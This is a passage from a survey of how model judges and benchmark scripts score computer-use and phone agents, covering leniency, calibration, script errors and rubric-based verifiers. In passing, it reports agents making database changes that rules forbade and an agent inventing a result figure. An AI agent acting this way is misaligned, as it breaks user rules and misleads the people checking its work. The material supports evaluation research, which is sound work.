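On the hard set, judges were least accurate on Windows runs and most accurate on phone runs. Run length may explain part of the difference. Phone tasks often take around a dozen steps, so the last five screenshots can show nearly half of the run. Desktop runs can last 100 steps, and an error on step 30 may be visible only in a screenshot that the judge never receives. Desktop screens also hold more windows and smaller text.

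Sun and colleagues didn't separate these causes. They could have compared runs of equal length on different platforms, or given the judges more of the early screenshots on Windows. OSReward has only 105 Windows runs in the full set and fewer in the hard set, so Windows' position at the bottom is less certain than the overall gap between the two sets. The tasks also differed between platforms. Phone agents worked in everyday apps such as a calendar or a recipe manager, while the desktop tasks included video editing and 3D modelling.

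### Side effects and wasted steps

Sun and colleagues also asked the judges to rate successful runs for efficiency and for alignment, meaning how closely the agent kept to the user's request.

The judges were much worse at rating alignment and efficiency than at recognising success. The researchers scored them by macro-recall, which gives each rating level equal weight, as balanced accuracy does for success and failure. A judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50%. On alignment, GPT-5.5 did best with 58.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 was barely better than a constant answer at 52.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was worse than one at 47.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on efficiency, with 71.4%.

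Judges gave nearly every run the top mark for alignment. They were somewhat better at ranking runs than at giving them the right mark. Across pairs of runs that humans had rated differently, GPT-5.5's ratings matched the human order 66.7% of the time, averaged over the two scales and counting a tie as half. A developer could use this ranking ability by adjusting the cut-off between marks, but it is still a weak signal.

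The test also includes no runs with serious side effects. Of the 439 runs with alignment labels, 380 have the top mark and 59 have the middle one, which covers brief or negligible departures such as an accidental click on an advertisement. Only one successful run caused lasting harm, and Sun and colleagues removed it as a safety concern. So these results don't show whether the judges would notice serious harm, such as an agent deleting someone's mail.

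Im offers some evidence on more serious cases, though again from text-based agents. In 11 runs, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these runs, depending on the information it received, and giving it the written policy didn't help. A stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. For side effects like these, a record of what changed on the machine is probably more useful than a better judge.

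### Limits of the protocol and newer models

Sun and colleagues used the same protocol for every model so that differences in the results would come from the models. Their figures therefore measure what a model can do with one request, one prompt and five screenshots, all of which a developer can change.

Judges make some errors because they lack evidence. If the last five screenshots don't show an earlier mistake and the agent doesn't mention it, a judge that sees nothing else can't find it. A judge that could look up earlier screenshots might. *VeriCUA* (2026) goes further and trains small judges to gather evidence, in up to two rounds of probing, before they decide.

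The prompt is another restriction, because a single set of rules has to cover tasks as different as a phone timer, a web search and a 3D model. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) instead gives the judge criteria suited to each task. It had the highest average F1, which combines precision and recall, among methods using the same number of images, including ZeroGUI and OS-Themis. This suggests that a judge can get more out of the same screenshots if it knows what to look for, but it doesn't show how many of OSReward's hard failures such a judge would catch.

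Other errors seem to come from the models themselves, because all the judges had the same evidence and some used it much better than others. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 138 of the 198 hard failures, GPT-4o 34 and Qwen3-VL-30B three. In the "git status" case, the terminal was on the screen.

The newest models in OSReward date from spring 2026, so the results don't cover the GPT-6 generation. Among the older models, fail recall on the hard set rose from 17.2% for GPT-4o to 64.6% for GPT-5, but only to 67.7% for GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5. GPT-5.5 improved more at recognising hard successes (66.3%, up from 43.0%). Newer models may well do better again, but these uneven gains don't support a simple forecast.

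A more recent test, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), includes GPT-6 Sol as a judge, though of code rather than screen use. It examines verdicts on patches that 35 agents wrote for 250 software problems. GPT-6 Sol was 39 points more likely to accept a failed patch if no other agent had solved the problem than if all of them had. So this newer model still accepts many failed patches, especially on hard problems.

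The study also compared failed patches for the same problem and found that judges accepted them more often when they came from stronger agents. This is a correlation, and the authors caution that making an agent more capable may not itself change how a judge behaves. But if screen agents follow the same pattern, a judge's error rate on OSReward will understate its error rate on agents stronger than those that produced the OSReward runs.

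## Judging desktop runs against the benchmarks' own scripts

OSReward's gold labels took about 800 hours of human work. It takes less work to test a judge on a benchmark that already has checking scripts and count how often its verdicts match theirs. Developers care about the match rate because they want judges for tasks that have no script. But scripts are sometimes wrong too, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

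### Five judges on three operating systems

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five vision-language models this way on Windows Agent Arena, OSWorld and macOSWorld, a collection of macOS tasks. Each judge received the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, but no actions, reasoning or earlier screenshots. It answered "done" or "not done" and gave a probability that the agent had completed the task. An answer counted as right if it matched the benchmark's own verdict.

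| Judge | macOSWorld | OSWorld | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 73% | 68% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 72% | 69% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 68% | 66% |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. Even the weakest judge did better on macOS than the best one did on Linux or Windows. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute this to more varied and visually ambiguous tasks on the other two systems.

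That may be right, but they don't report how the errors divide into wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, or what share of the runs succeeded on each benchmark. If most of the macOS runs had the same outcome, that could partly explain the high scores there.

### How much a judge's confidence is worth

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the agent succeeds. Among the runs to which it gives an 80% chance of success, about 80% should be successes. Sumyk and Kosovan measure the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

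Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that eight of ten runs succeeded and three judges each accept all ten. All three are 80% accurate, but their Brier scores differ:

| Probabilities the judge gives | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 99% for every run | 0.196 |
| 80% for every run | 0.160 |
| 95% for the eight successes, 55% for the two failures | 0.063 |

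The Brier score measures more than calibration. A judge that gives every run a 99% chance of success is overconfident. A judge that gives every run 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a developer find the two failures. The judge with the best score isn't perfectly calibrated, since none of the runs it rated at 55% succeeded, but it is the most useful because a person could check just those two runs.

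GPT-4o had the best (lowest) scores, with 0.058 on macOSWorld, 0.074 on OSWorld and 0.091 on Windows Agent Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly worse on all three, even though it was more accurate on two of them. The three open models scored between 0.097 and 0.167.

GPT-4o's Windows score of 0.091 is surprisingly good for a judge that was wrong 29% of the time. If it answered "done" whenever its probability was above 50%, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.5² = 0.25, so the errors alone contribute at least 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.073 to the score. GPT-4o must then have given probabilities close to 50% on most of its mistakes and been much more confident when it was right. A developer could then catch most of the errors by checking the runs with probabilities near 50%. A different cut-off between "done" and "not done" could also explain the score, and Sumyk and Kosovan don't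 state theirs. A developer would do well to repeat the measurement before relying on these probabilities.

### When two judges agree against the script

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with each other more than any other pair of judges did on macOSWorld and OSWorld, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.71. On Windows, they agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the script. Their kappa there was 0.66, which means they gave the same verdict on at least about 83% of runs, while GPT-4o matched the script on 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 75%.

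By the same reasoning as for OSReward's top judges, both must have contradicted the script on at least about (29 + 25 − 17) / 2 = 18.5% of runs. If their mismatches were unrelated, both would have contradicted it on about 7% of runs.

One explanation is that both judges lacked the same evidence. A single screenshot often can't show whether a file was saved or a background setting changed. But the scripts could also have been wrong on some of these runs, and accuracy measured against the scripts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

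If a script is right on 90% of runs, a perfect judge would agree with it on only 90% of them. A judge that is right on 85% of runs, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the script's, would agree with it on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%. Agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy if the judge and the script both fail to check the same requirement.

Scripts are therefore better for comparing judges on the same runs than for measuring how often one judge errs. Even the comparison becomes unreliable among the highest-scoring judges, because a judge can lose points for correctly disagreeing with a script that is wrong.

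### The same judges against human labels

Sumyk and Kosovan had earlier tested the same five models against human labels in *Are We Done Yet?* (2025). They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, 1,260 in all, ranging from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result. Three agents attempted the tasks: OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use agent and the open model UI-TARS. The judges again saw only the instruction and the final screen.

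The best result was 73%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging UI-TARS, and the worst was 52%, for LLaVA judging the same agent. GPT-4o scored between 61% and 69%, depending on the agent, compared with 91% on macOSWorld. The operating system and the kind of evidence were the same in both studies, so macOS runs aren't inherently easy to judge. The gap must come from the tasks, the agents, the mix of successes and failures, or the change from scripts to people.

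Windows runs aren't always hard to judge either. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compares a newer judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, with the consensus of two people on 100 Windows tasks, and reports a kappa of 0.83 for the final verdicts. The judge also assessed 518 intermediate checkpoints. Its wrong acceptances came from actions that looked successful in the history while another window hid the real state. Its wrong rejections came from results that the agent had achieved and then hidden by minimising or switching windows. A judge that sees only the final screen can't correct a rejection of this kind, because it has no earlier screenshot to check.

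### Sending the verdict back to the agent

Sumyk and Kosovan also used the macOS judges to help the agents. If a judge rejected a run, the agent received the judge's explanation and tried once more, starting from the state in which it had left the machine. This raised success rates by an average of 27% relative to the starting rate, so an agent at 40% would rise to about 51%. The largest relative gain was 61%, and weaker agents tended to gain more.

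Judges with such modest accuracy could help this much because a wrong verdict does little harm here. The main risk is a wrong rejection, after which Pan and colleagues' web agents nearly always failed. The desktop agents continued from the current screen, which gave them a better chance of noticing that the work was done.

The study doesn't compare this with giving agents a second attempt but no explanation, so some of the gain may come from the extra time alone.

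### Newer judges on three benchmarks

Sun and colleagues ran the OSReward judges on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' scripts. They consider about 90% agreement enough for a judge to replace the script. The best judges came close to that on Android and within about six percentage points of it on the web, but on the desktop they disagreed with the scripts on roughly a quarter of runs. Every judge agreed with the scripts most often on Android, less often on the web, and least often on the desktop.

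On OSWorld, 88% of the mismatches were runs that the judge accepted but the script scored as failures, which fits the leniency that Sun and colleagues found with human labels. The mismatches were concentrated in long runs and in applications whose results are hard to verify. Past 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the reported false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. These false positive rates fit the 88% only if they are shares of all verdicts, which would mean the judges accepted a larger share of the failed runs than the reported rates suggest.

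Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm that a long task is complete. That is plausible, but longer runs probably also fail more often, as they do in OSReward. More failures lower a lenient judge's accuracy even if it is no worse at recognising each one. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and 80% of failures. If a quarter of the short runs fail, it is right on 76% of them. If 46% of the long runs fail, it is right on only about 60% of those. The higher failure rate could therefore explain most of the drop. Comparing fail recall on short and long runs would show how much of the drop the missing screenshots could explain.

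*VeriCUA* tests more directly whether missing evidence is the problem. Its verifier explores the machine after a run ends, lists what the instruction requires, and reads screens, files or databases to check each item. The comparison below uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for all three methods. ScienceBoard is a set of tasks in scientific desktop software.

| Agreement with the benchmark's script | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
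|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with one request | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| New script written by the model | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| VeriCUA | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |

On OSWorld, the single-request judge accepted 27.9% of the runs that the script had scored as failures, and VeriCUA accepted 13.9%. Some of this improvement arises because VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld runs, and the comparison counts those as rejections. On the runs it decided, it matched the script 88.7% of the time. Access to the machine therefore seems to remove many of the mismatches, but not all of them.

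### Whose mistake is it?

Some mismatches are clearly the judge's fault. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells. It typed both words into one cell, which looks almost right in a screenshot, but a script that reads the workbook finds the error immediately.

In another of their examples, the script was at fault. An agent had to import three photos into the photo editor darktable, then tag and rate them. It did everything correctly, but the script marked four of the ten checks as failed. The script looked for the list of tags in one database file, while the program kept it in another, and the script counted the resulting error as a missing tag. A judge that saw the tag on the screen was right to accept the run.

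The task itself can also be the problem. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found an OSWorld task that involves showing the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. No agent can pass it, however a judge rates the attempt. Sun and colleagues point out that other instructions are so vague that no verdict is definitely right.

Finally, a judge and a script can disagree because they apply different rules. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* relabelled 272 OSWorld runs by hand and also marked runs as failures for harmful side effects, which a script may not check for.

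### Dividing the blame

To find the cause of a particular mismatch, an evaluator first needs a copy of the machine as the agent left it. VeriCUA saves one after each Android run, so that every later check starts from the same state. The evaluator could then proceed as follows:

1. Give the judge the evidence it lacked, such as the saved file or an earlier screenshot. If it now agrees with the script, missing evidence was probably the cause.
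2. If they still disagree, ask several people who haven't seen either verdict to examine the run and the machine. If the requested result is there, the script is probably wrong. If it isn't, the judge misread the evidence.
3. If the people disagree with one another even with full evidence, check whether the instruction allows more than one reading.

Existing studies have done parts of this. Dong and colleagues used two model judges and two groups of people to review 57 runs that OSWorld's scripts had scored as failures. They concluded that 47 were real failures, eight were valid solutions and two came from broken tasks. The labels are imperfect, since agreement between the two human groups had a kappa of only 0.59 on the runs they both reviewed. But those runs deliberately included every case on which the models had disagreed.

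Eight out of 57 is 14%. If the same share of the failures in VeriCUA's OSWorld test were really successes, and the single-request judge accepted all of them, they would account for half of its apparent false acceptance rate of 27.9%. The estimate is rough because the runs came from different agents and the sample is small. Sampling error alone means these successes could account for anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths of the apparent false acceptances.

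*VeriCUA* also reports an attempt to settle disputed labels on stored runs using a model. Without knowing the source of each verdict, the model agreed with VeriCUA on 63% of the runs flagged as possible labelling errors, with the clearest support on OSWorld. Human judges would have been more convincing, because a model may make the same mistakes as the verifier.

How often the scripts are to blame for a disagreement also depends on how carefully they are maintained. Wei and colleagues had models write scripts for 33 desktop applications, then compared the scripts' verdicts with a model's on 450 easy tasks. They found at least one disagreement on 159 tasks and attributed 76 of these, nearly half, to the script. An automated process repaired the scripts for 68 of the 76.

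They then compared the repaired scripts and a judge with human labels on 120 other runs. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 and the judge on 95, even though the judge could request extra screenshots. The scripts were wrong on seven runs and the judge on 25, so the judge was at fault in at least 78% of their disagreements (25 of 32 if no errors overlapped). Before the repairs, the scripts had agreed with people on only about 85% of these runs.

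This comparison somewhat favours the scripts, because the scripts and the judge used the same checklist. If the checklist omitted a requirement, a script could overlook it without losing points. Other model-written scripts have done worse. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that experts agreed with such scripts on 82.5% of 160 runs, and on 78% of the 100 that used OSWorld's applications.

Runs that both the judge and the script accept need checking too, as with EvoCUA's training tasks. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that the scripts scored as failures, so their audit can't show how often the judge and the script miss the same error.

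## Judging phone agents

Model judges have done better on phones than on any other platform, measured against both OSReward's human labels and benchmark scripts. One likely reason is that phone runs are short, so a judge can see almost the whole run. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs collected for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had more than 48 screenshots. Phones also usually show one app at a time, so each screenshot contains less to misread.

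Evidence of what a phone agent did disappears quickly from the screen. If an agent sends a message and then opens the calendar, the last screenshot shows only the calendar. The message is still in the messaging app's database, but whether a script can read that database depends on the app and the phone.

### How AndroidWorld's scripts read a phone

AndroidWorld's scripts use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that lets a computer read a phone's files, settings and app data. Many Android apps keep their data in SQLite, a common database format, so a script can often query the app's own records. In one of Rawles and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to create a playlist in the VLC media player with certain files in a certain order:

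1. The setup code picks a playlist name and file names at random, then creates the video files along with decoys that don't belong in the playlist.
2. The agent works through the screen.
3. The script queries VLC's database for the playlist's contents and checks that they match the requested files in the requested order.

The names change every time, so an agent can't memorise the answer, but the script has to work for every version of the task. Six programmers who tried out the tasks found over 30 bugs. If the user asks a question, the script calculates the answer from the data the setup code planted. The setup also keeps the decoys from changing the answer, so if the question is about events on 15 October, no decoy event can have that date.

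Wang and colleagues found that these scripts matched human labels on 94.6% of 205 runs. The scripts' precision and recall imply that they rejected ten runs that the annotators had accepted and accepted one that the annotators had rejected. Some of the ten may be human errors, since the annotators saw only the record of the run, while a script can check, for instance, whether the agent actually saved a note.

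Other rejections are clearly caused by errors in the script. *ScopeAct* (2026) lists five kinds of AndroidWorld task whose scripts reject correct results. For example, Android's settings show 100% brightness for any internal value from 249 to 255, but the script accepts only 255. Fixing the five scripts changed up to 12 of 348 results per agent.

Even a few points matter now that *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a score of 100%. In one of the five tasks, the agent must copy the expenses marked "Reimbursable" in a file. The script passes the agent only if the copied notes leave out that word, although a user might accept either version. The system that scored 100% has a rule for leaving such markers out, so part of its score may come from matching the script's conventions.

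How a developer runs the benchmark can matter far more than these errors. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-30B completed 48% of the tasks on the standard emulator and 23% when the same phone software ran in a Docker container.

### Closed apps and iPhones

Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. Most shopping, taxi and social media apps require a login and keep the decisive record, such as whether an order went through, on the company's servers, where a researcher's script can't reach it. According to *AndroidLens* (2025), many commercial apps also block access to the text description of the screen, leaving only screenshots.

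Apple's iOS is more closed than Android. Outside developers can get a list of the elements on the screen through Apple's testing framework, but they need a Mac running Apple's developer software, and the list doesn't include the app's stored data. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), which checks phone agents for unsafe behaviour, relies on records of system state that Android provides even without administrator access. Its authors say the method is harder to apply to iOS.

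For these apps, the realistic choice is between a person and a model judge.

### Thirty judges on 931 runs

Wang and colleagues took 289 tasks from six Android benchmarks, covering 59 apps, and had four agents attempt them. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, and two to four of them read each run independently. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for OSReward. The students settled disagreements by discussion. The final set has 492 successes and 439 failures.

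The researchers adapted five judging methods from existing benchmarks and added a simple one of their own. They ran each method with five models, making 30 judges. The table gives results with Gemini 3 Flash, and the last column shows how much accuracy varied across the five models. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Main evidence for the judge | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall | Accuracy across models |
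|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 90.9 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 84.9–90.9 |
| SPA-Bench | Every screenshot, with taps marked | 89.8 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 80.1–90.6 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements, summary of steps | 89.3 | 88.6 | 91.7 | 82.8–89.3 |
| AndroidArena | Text list of actions and screen elements | 87.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 79.0–88.2 |
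| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 76.4–83.8 |
| A3, sub-goals | Screenshots checked against each sub-goal | 83.7 | 88.5 | 79.5 | 78.1–83.7 |

The most accurate judge, the simple baseline with Gemini 3 Flash, missed about 18 of the 492 successes but accepted about 67 of the 439 failures, so it is lenient, like most of OSReward's judges.

More elaborate methods didn't reliably help. With GPT-5-mini, the simple baseline scored 90.8% and SPA-Bench's method scored 90.6%, but SPA-Bench's method used about six times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that models process). WebJudge, the three-step method designed for web agents, scored 87.6% with the same model and used 20 times as many tokens as the baseline.

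When the baseline received only the final screenshot instead of more of the run, its accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

### The model or the method?

To find out whether the method or the model matters more, Wang and colleagues divided the variation among the 30 accuracy scores into parts. The method explains 49% of it and the model 21%. The remaining 30% comes from particular combinations of the two working unusually well or badly. But most of the method's share is due to the two A3 methods, which did worst. Without them, the method explains 11% and the model 49%.

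The researchers conclude that, among competitive methods, the choice of model matters most. This is reasonable, although they decided which methods counted as competitive after seeing the scores. A developer should first avoid a poor method, since GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% with the simple baseline but 76.4% with A3's final-state method. After that, a better model is likely to help more than a more complicated procedure.

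The method can change whether a model's errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. GPT-5-mini's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 62 runs and wrongly rejected 24 with the simple baseline, but wrongly accepted about 32 and wrongly rejected 187 with A3's final-state method. It therefore makes little sense to call a model strict or lenient without saying what evidence it received.

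### Typical mistakes

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five adapted methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were wrongly rejected. With the older open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and 71 of them were wrongly accepted.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely too heavily on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the folder the user wanted and then moved to another screen, so the judges concluded it had failed. They also rejected a run in which the agent added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. A third mistake was partly due to the wording of the instruction. The user asked the agent to "start chatting," and the judges expected it to send a message, but the benchmark required only that it open a new conversation.

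When Qwen misjudged a run, it had usually overlooked part of the task. When the user wanted the nearest car park, it accepted a run where the agent opened one without checking the distance. It also accepted a note with the right name and text, though the agent had never saved it. Both models sometimes accepted a screen that only looked right. For instance, an agent asked to find the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London stopped at a page of search results without naming a flight.

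More screenshots would probably fix the folder error, but not the unsaved note, because the judge already had the relevant screen.

### Judging commercial apps

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang et al., 2026) tests a judge on 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps. Each task has a written guideline listing what the agent must do, how good any text or image it produces must be, and what it must avoid, such as completing a payment that the user only wanted to preview. The judge goes through the agent's run one step at a time and takes notes, so it has a record of details that appear only briefly, such as a price. It then checks the notes against the guideline.

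With Gemini 3 Pro, this judge matched expert labels on 87.4% of 879 runs. But only 213 were successes, so rejecting every run would have been 76% accurate. The judge accepted 188 of the successes and 86 of the failures, for a precision of 69%. Its verdicts would give a success rate of 31%, when the true rate is 24%. With GPT-4o, it accepted 279 failures, and its accuracy fell to 66%.

People without special training weren't a good alternative to the model judge. Sui and colleagues gave five such people 100 runs that were hard to judge by eye. The five matched the expert labels on 49% to 60% of the runs without the guideline and 56% to 67% with it. The model judge matched 73% with the guideline.

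*MobileGym* (2026) reports a similar error rate for another judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, on real phones. The judge was wrong on 12 of 118 runs, not counting 30 obvious failures that it judged correctly.

### Whole runs and single screenshots on iOS

Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps for *iOSWorld* and filled them with one fictional person's data. A food order in one app, for example, has a matching charge in the banking app. Some of the 133 tasks require the agent to work out a habit from this data, such as the person's usual commute.

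The researchers chose a model, GPT-5.4 Mini, as the judge, though they wrote the apps and could presumably have written scripts to read the data instead. The judge receives every screenshot, all the actions and the agent's answer, then gives a verdict on the task and on each item in a rubric, which averages 8.4 items.

They also tested a version that scores each screenshot separately. If any screenshot seems to satisfy an item, the agent keeps the credit for the rest of the run. Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 to check both versions:

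| Judge reads | Agreement on success | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on rubric items | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 89% | 0.77 | 86% | 0.69 |
| Single screenshots | 80% | 0.61 | 81% | 0.51 |

The single-screenshot judge wrongly credited 188 rubric items, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge. One screenshot can suggest that a step is complete when a later one shows that it isn't, and the single-screenshot judge's scoring rule never takes credit away.

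The share of rubric items that the whole-run judge credited correlated at 0.85 with the share that people credited. This measures partial credit, and an agent can satisfy most of a rubric and still fail the task. The judge and the graders always agreed on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but disagreed on about 15% of the items about what it reported. Only one person graded each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

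Jang and colleagues then had five other models judge the same runs:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (original judge) | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

GPT-5.4 did worst, although it is a larger model than GPT-5.4 Mini. It wrongly rejected 27 runs and wrongly accepted only one. These counts imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs, or 41%. The original judge's error counts imply the same number, but the researchers list a human pass rate of 35.2% elsewhere. If 41% is right, all six judges were stricter than people, the opposite of the usual pattern. This may be because the prompt allows credit for a rubric item only if there is clear evidence for it.

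The original judge agreed less with people on runs by other agents. Kappa was 0.60 for 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, though these samples are small.

### Do judges favour their own family?

If a company's model judges an agent built on that company's models, it may be too generous, as WebVoyager's results hinted in 2024.

Jang and colleagues checked for favouritism by having Gemini 3 Flash re-score runs by two OpenAI agents. The pass rate was three percentage points higher under Gemini than under OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. This alone doesn't rule out favouritism, because Gemini could be a more lenient judge. But on the Claude runs in the table above, the pass rate was about four points lower under Gemini, so GPT-5.4 Mini was relatively harsh on OpenAI's agents.

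Wang and colleagues ran a more careful test using only failed runs. They measured how much more often a judge accepted failures from its own family than from other agents, then subtracted the gap between those same two groups of failures for judges from other families. The subtraction is needed because some agents' failures are more convincing to every judge.

Across the six methods, Qwen was 8.8 points harsher on failed runs by its own model family. GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points more lenient on its own family's, which could easily be chance. With the simple baseline alone, GPT-5-mini was 11 points more lenient, and the margin of error barely excluded zero. That estimate comes from 56 failed runs and is one of several comparisons, so it is weak evidence of bias. A developer who uses one model as both agent and judge should still test the combination.

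### Which decisions a phone judge can make

A script is still the better choice for apps whose data it can read, mainly because it so rarely marks a failed run as successful. The best of the 30 judges was right on 95.1% of the 205 AndroidWorld runs, slightly more often than the scripts, but it was identified as the best only after the results were known. The judge that did best on the other five benchmarks scored 90.6% on AndroidWorld.

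A good judge can rank agents that differ widely in ability. Wang and colleagues compared success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the most accurate judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. But the true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, and the judge's estimates were off by an average of 6.4 points, so these results don't support using a judge to decide between two agents a few points apart.

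Training is riskier. The same researchers trained a small agent on AndroidWorld tasks with four different sources of reward, then scored all four versions with the scripts:

| Source of rewards | Accuracy of the rewards | Agent's best score on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's scripts | 94.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 26.4% |

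The scripts had an advantage because they also did the final scoring. Each source had only one training run. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted far fewer runs than Qwen, but the agents trained with them both finished training at 25.9%, so this experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm.

Judges are more useful for filtering training data, because the developer can discard doubtful runs. When Wang and colleagues required five of the six methods to accept a run, GPT-5-mini's precision rose to 95.1%, but its success recall fell to 67.4%. If the agent succeeded only a fifth of the time, precision under the same rule would be about 81%.

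A judge can replace untrained reviewers for a rough comparison of agents on commercial apps. Developers still need trained people to label a sample from their own agent and apps, because the precision of Sui and colleagues' judge ranged from 41% to 69%, depending on the model.

None of these tests measures whether a judge would notice an agent giving away personal data. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) describes ten apps built to record everything an agent types into a form, even if the agent never submits it. Commercial apps rarely give researchers such a record, and a check of the final state would miss an agent that filled in an optional box and then left without submitting the form.

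## The Universal Verifier: a judge built around rubrics

On phones, elaborate judging methods rarely did better than a simple one. The Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research and Browserbase released in April 2026, is the best evidence that an elaborate method can do better, at least on the web. Rosset and colleagues built it from about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. For each task, a model writes a rubric, gathers evidence on each criterion separately, and gives one verdict on how well the agent worked and another on whether the user got what they wanted.

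Browserbase used to score agents by comparing their steps with a fixed correct path on static websites. It stopped because real tasks have many valid solutions and websites keep changing.

### Judging one shopping trip

In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wants the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health, bought on Amazon. The run has 14 screenshots, and the verifier judges it as follows:

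1. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, without seeing the run. There are three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the final order but no further. The model then gives provisional scores based on the text of the agent's actions.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The tenth screenshot gets 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two criteria. The last one gets 0, 6 and 10.
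3. The software keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If two tie, it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.
4. A model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion.
5. The model settles any conditional criteria. This task has none, but "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic" would have two, and only one of them could apply.
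6. The model checks the rubric's assumptions against the evidence, since the rubric's author couldn't know what the agent would find.
7. The model scores the whole rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence. Here the agent had copied the brand name Cardon as "Caron," which costs it a point.
8. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty, and deducts points according to how serious they are.
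9. The model decides the outcome by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A final step sorts the agent's errors by type and records where each one happened. Developers can also run steps 7 to 9 several times, then take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

Scoring the rubric both with and without screenshots helps expose invented claims. In another run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard measure by 6.2%, but the research paper open on its screen gave 2.8%. The verifier also penalises claims with no basis in the record and conclusions drawn from an incomplete search, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. It accepts some conclusions based on missing information, so an agent may report that a business has no online booking if no page shows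 any.

The user asked the agent to buy the face wash, but Microsoft had trained Fara-7B, the agent that produced the verifier's test runs, never to take an irreversible step such as placing an order. The third criterion reflects that training. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that asks the user for approval and then completes the purchase. They also changed the verifier's rules for one benchmark, because the verifier had penalised agents for stopping at a form they could only have completed by inventing personal details. A rubric like this therefore contains decisions about how agents should behave, which can change from one agent to the next.

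The procedure needs many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots. A smaller model can do the rating, and the calls can run in parallel.

### The process score

Each criterion carries a number of points. The process score is the share of the available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

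In one task, the user asks the agent to report what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, or to say so if there are no flights.

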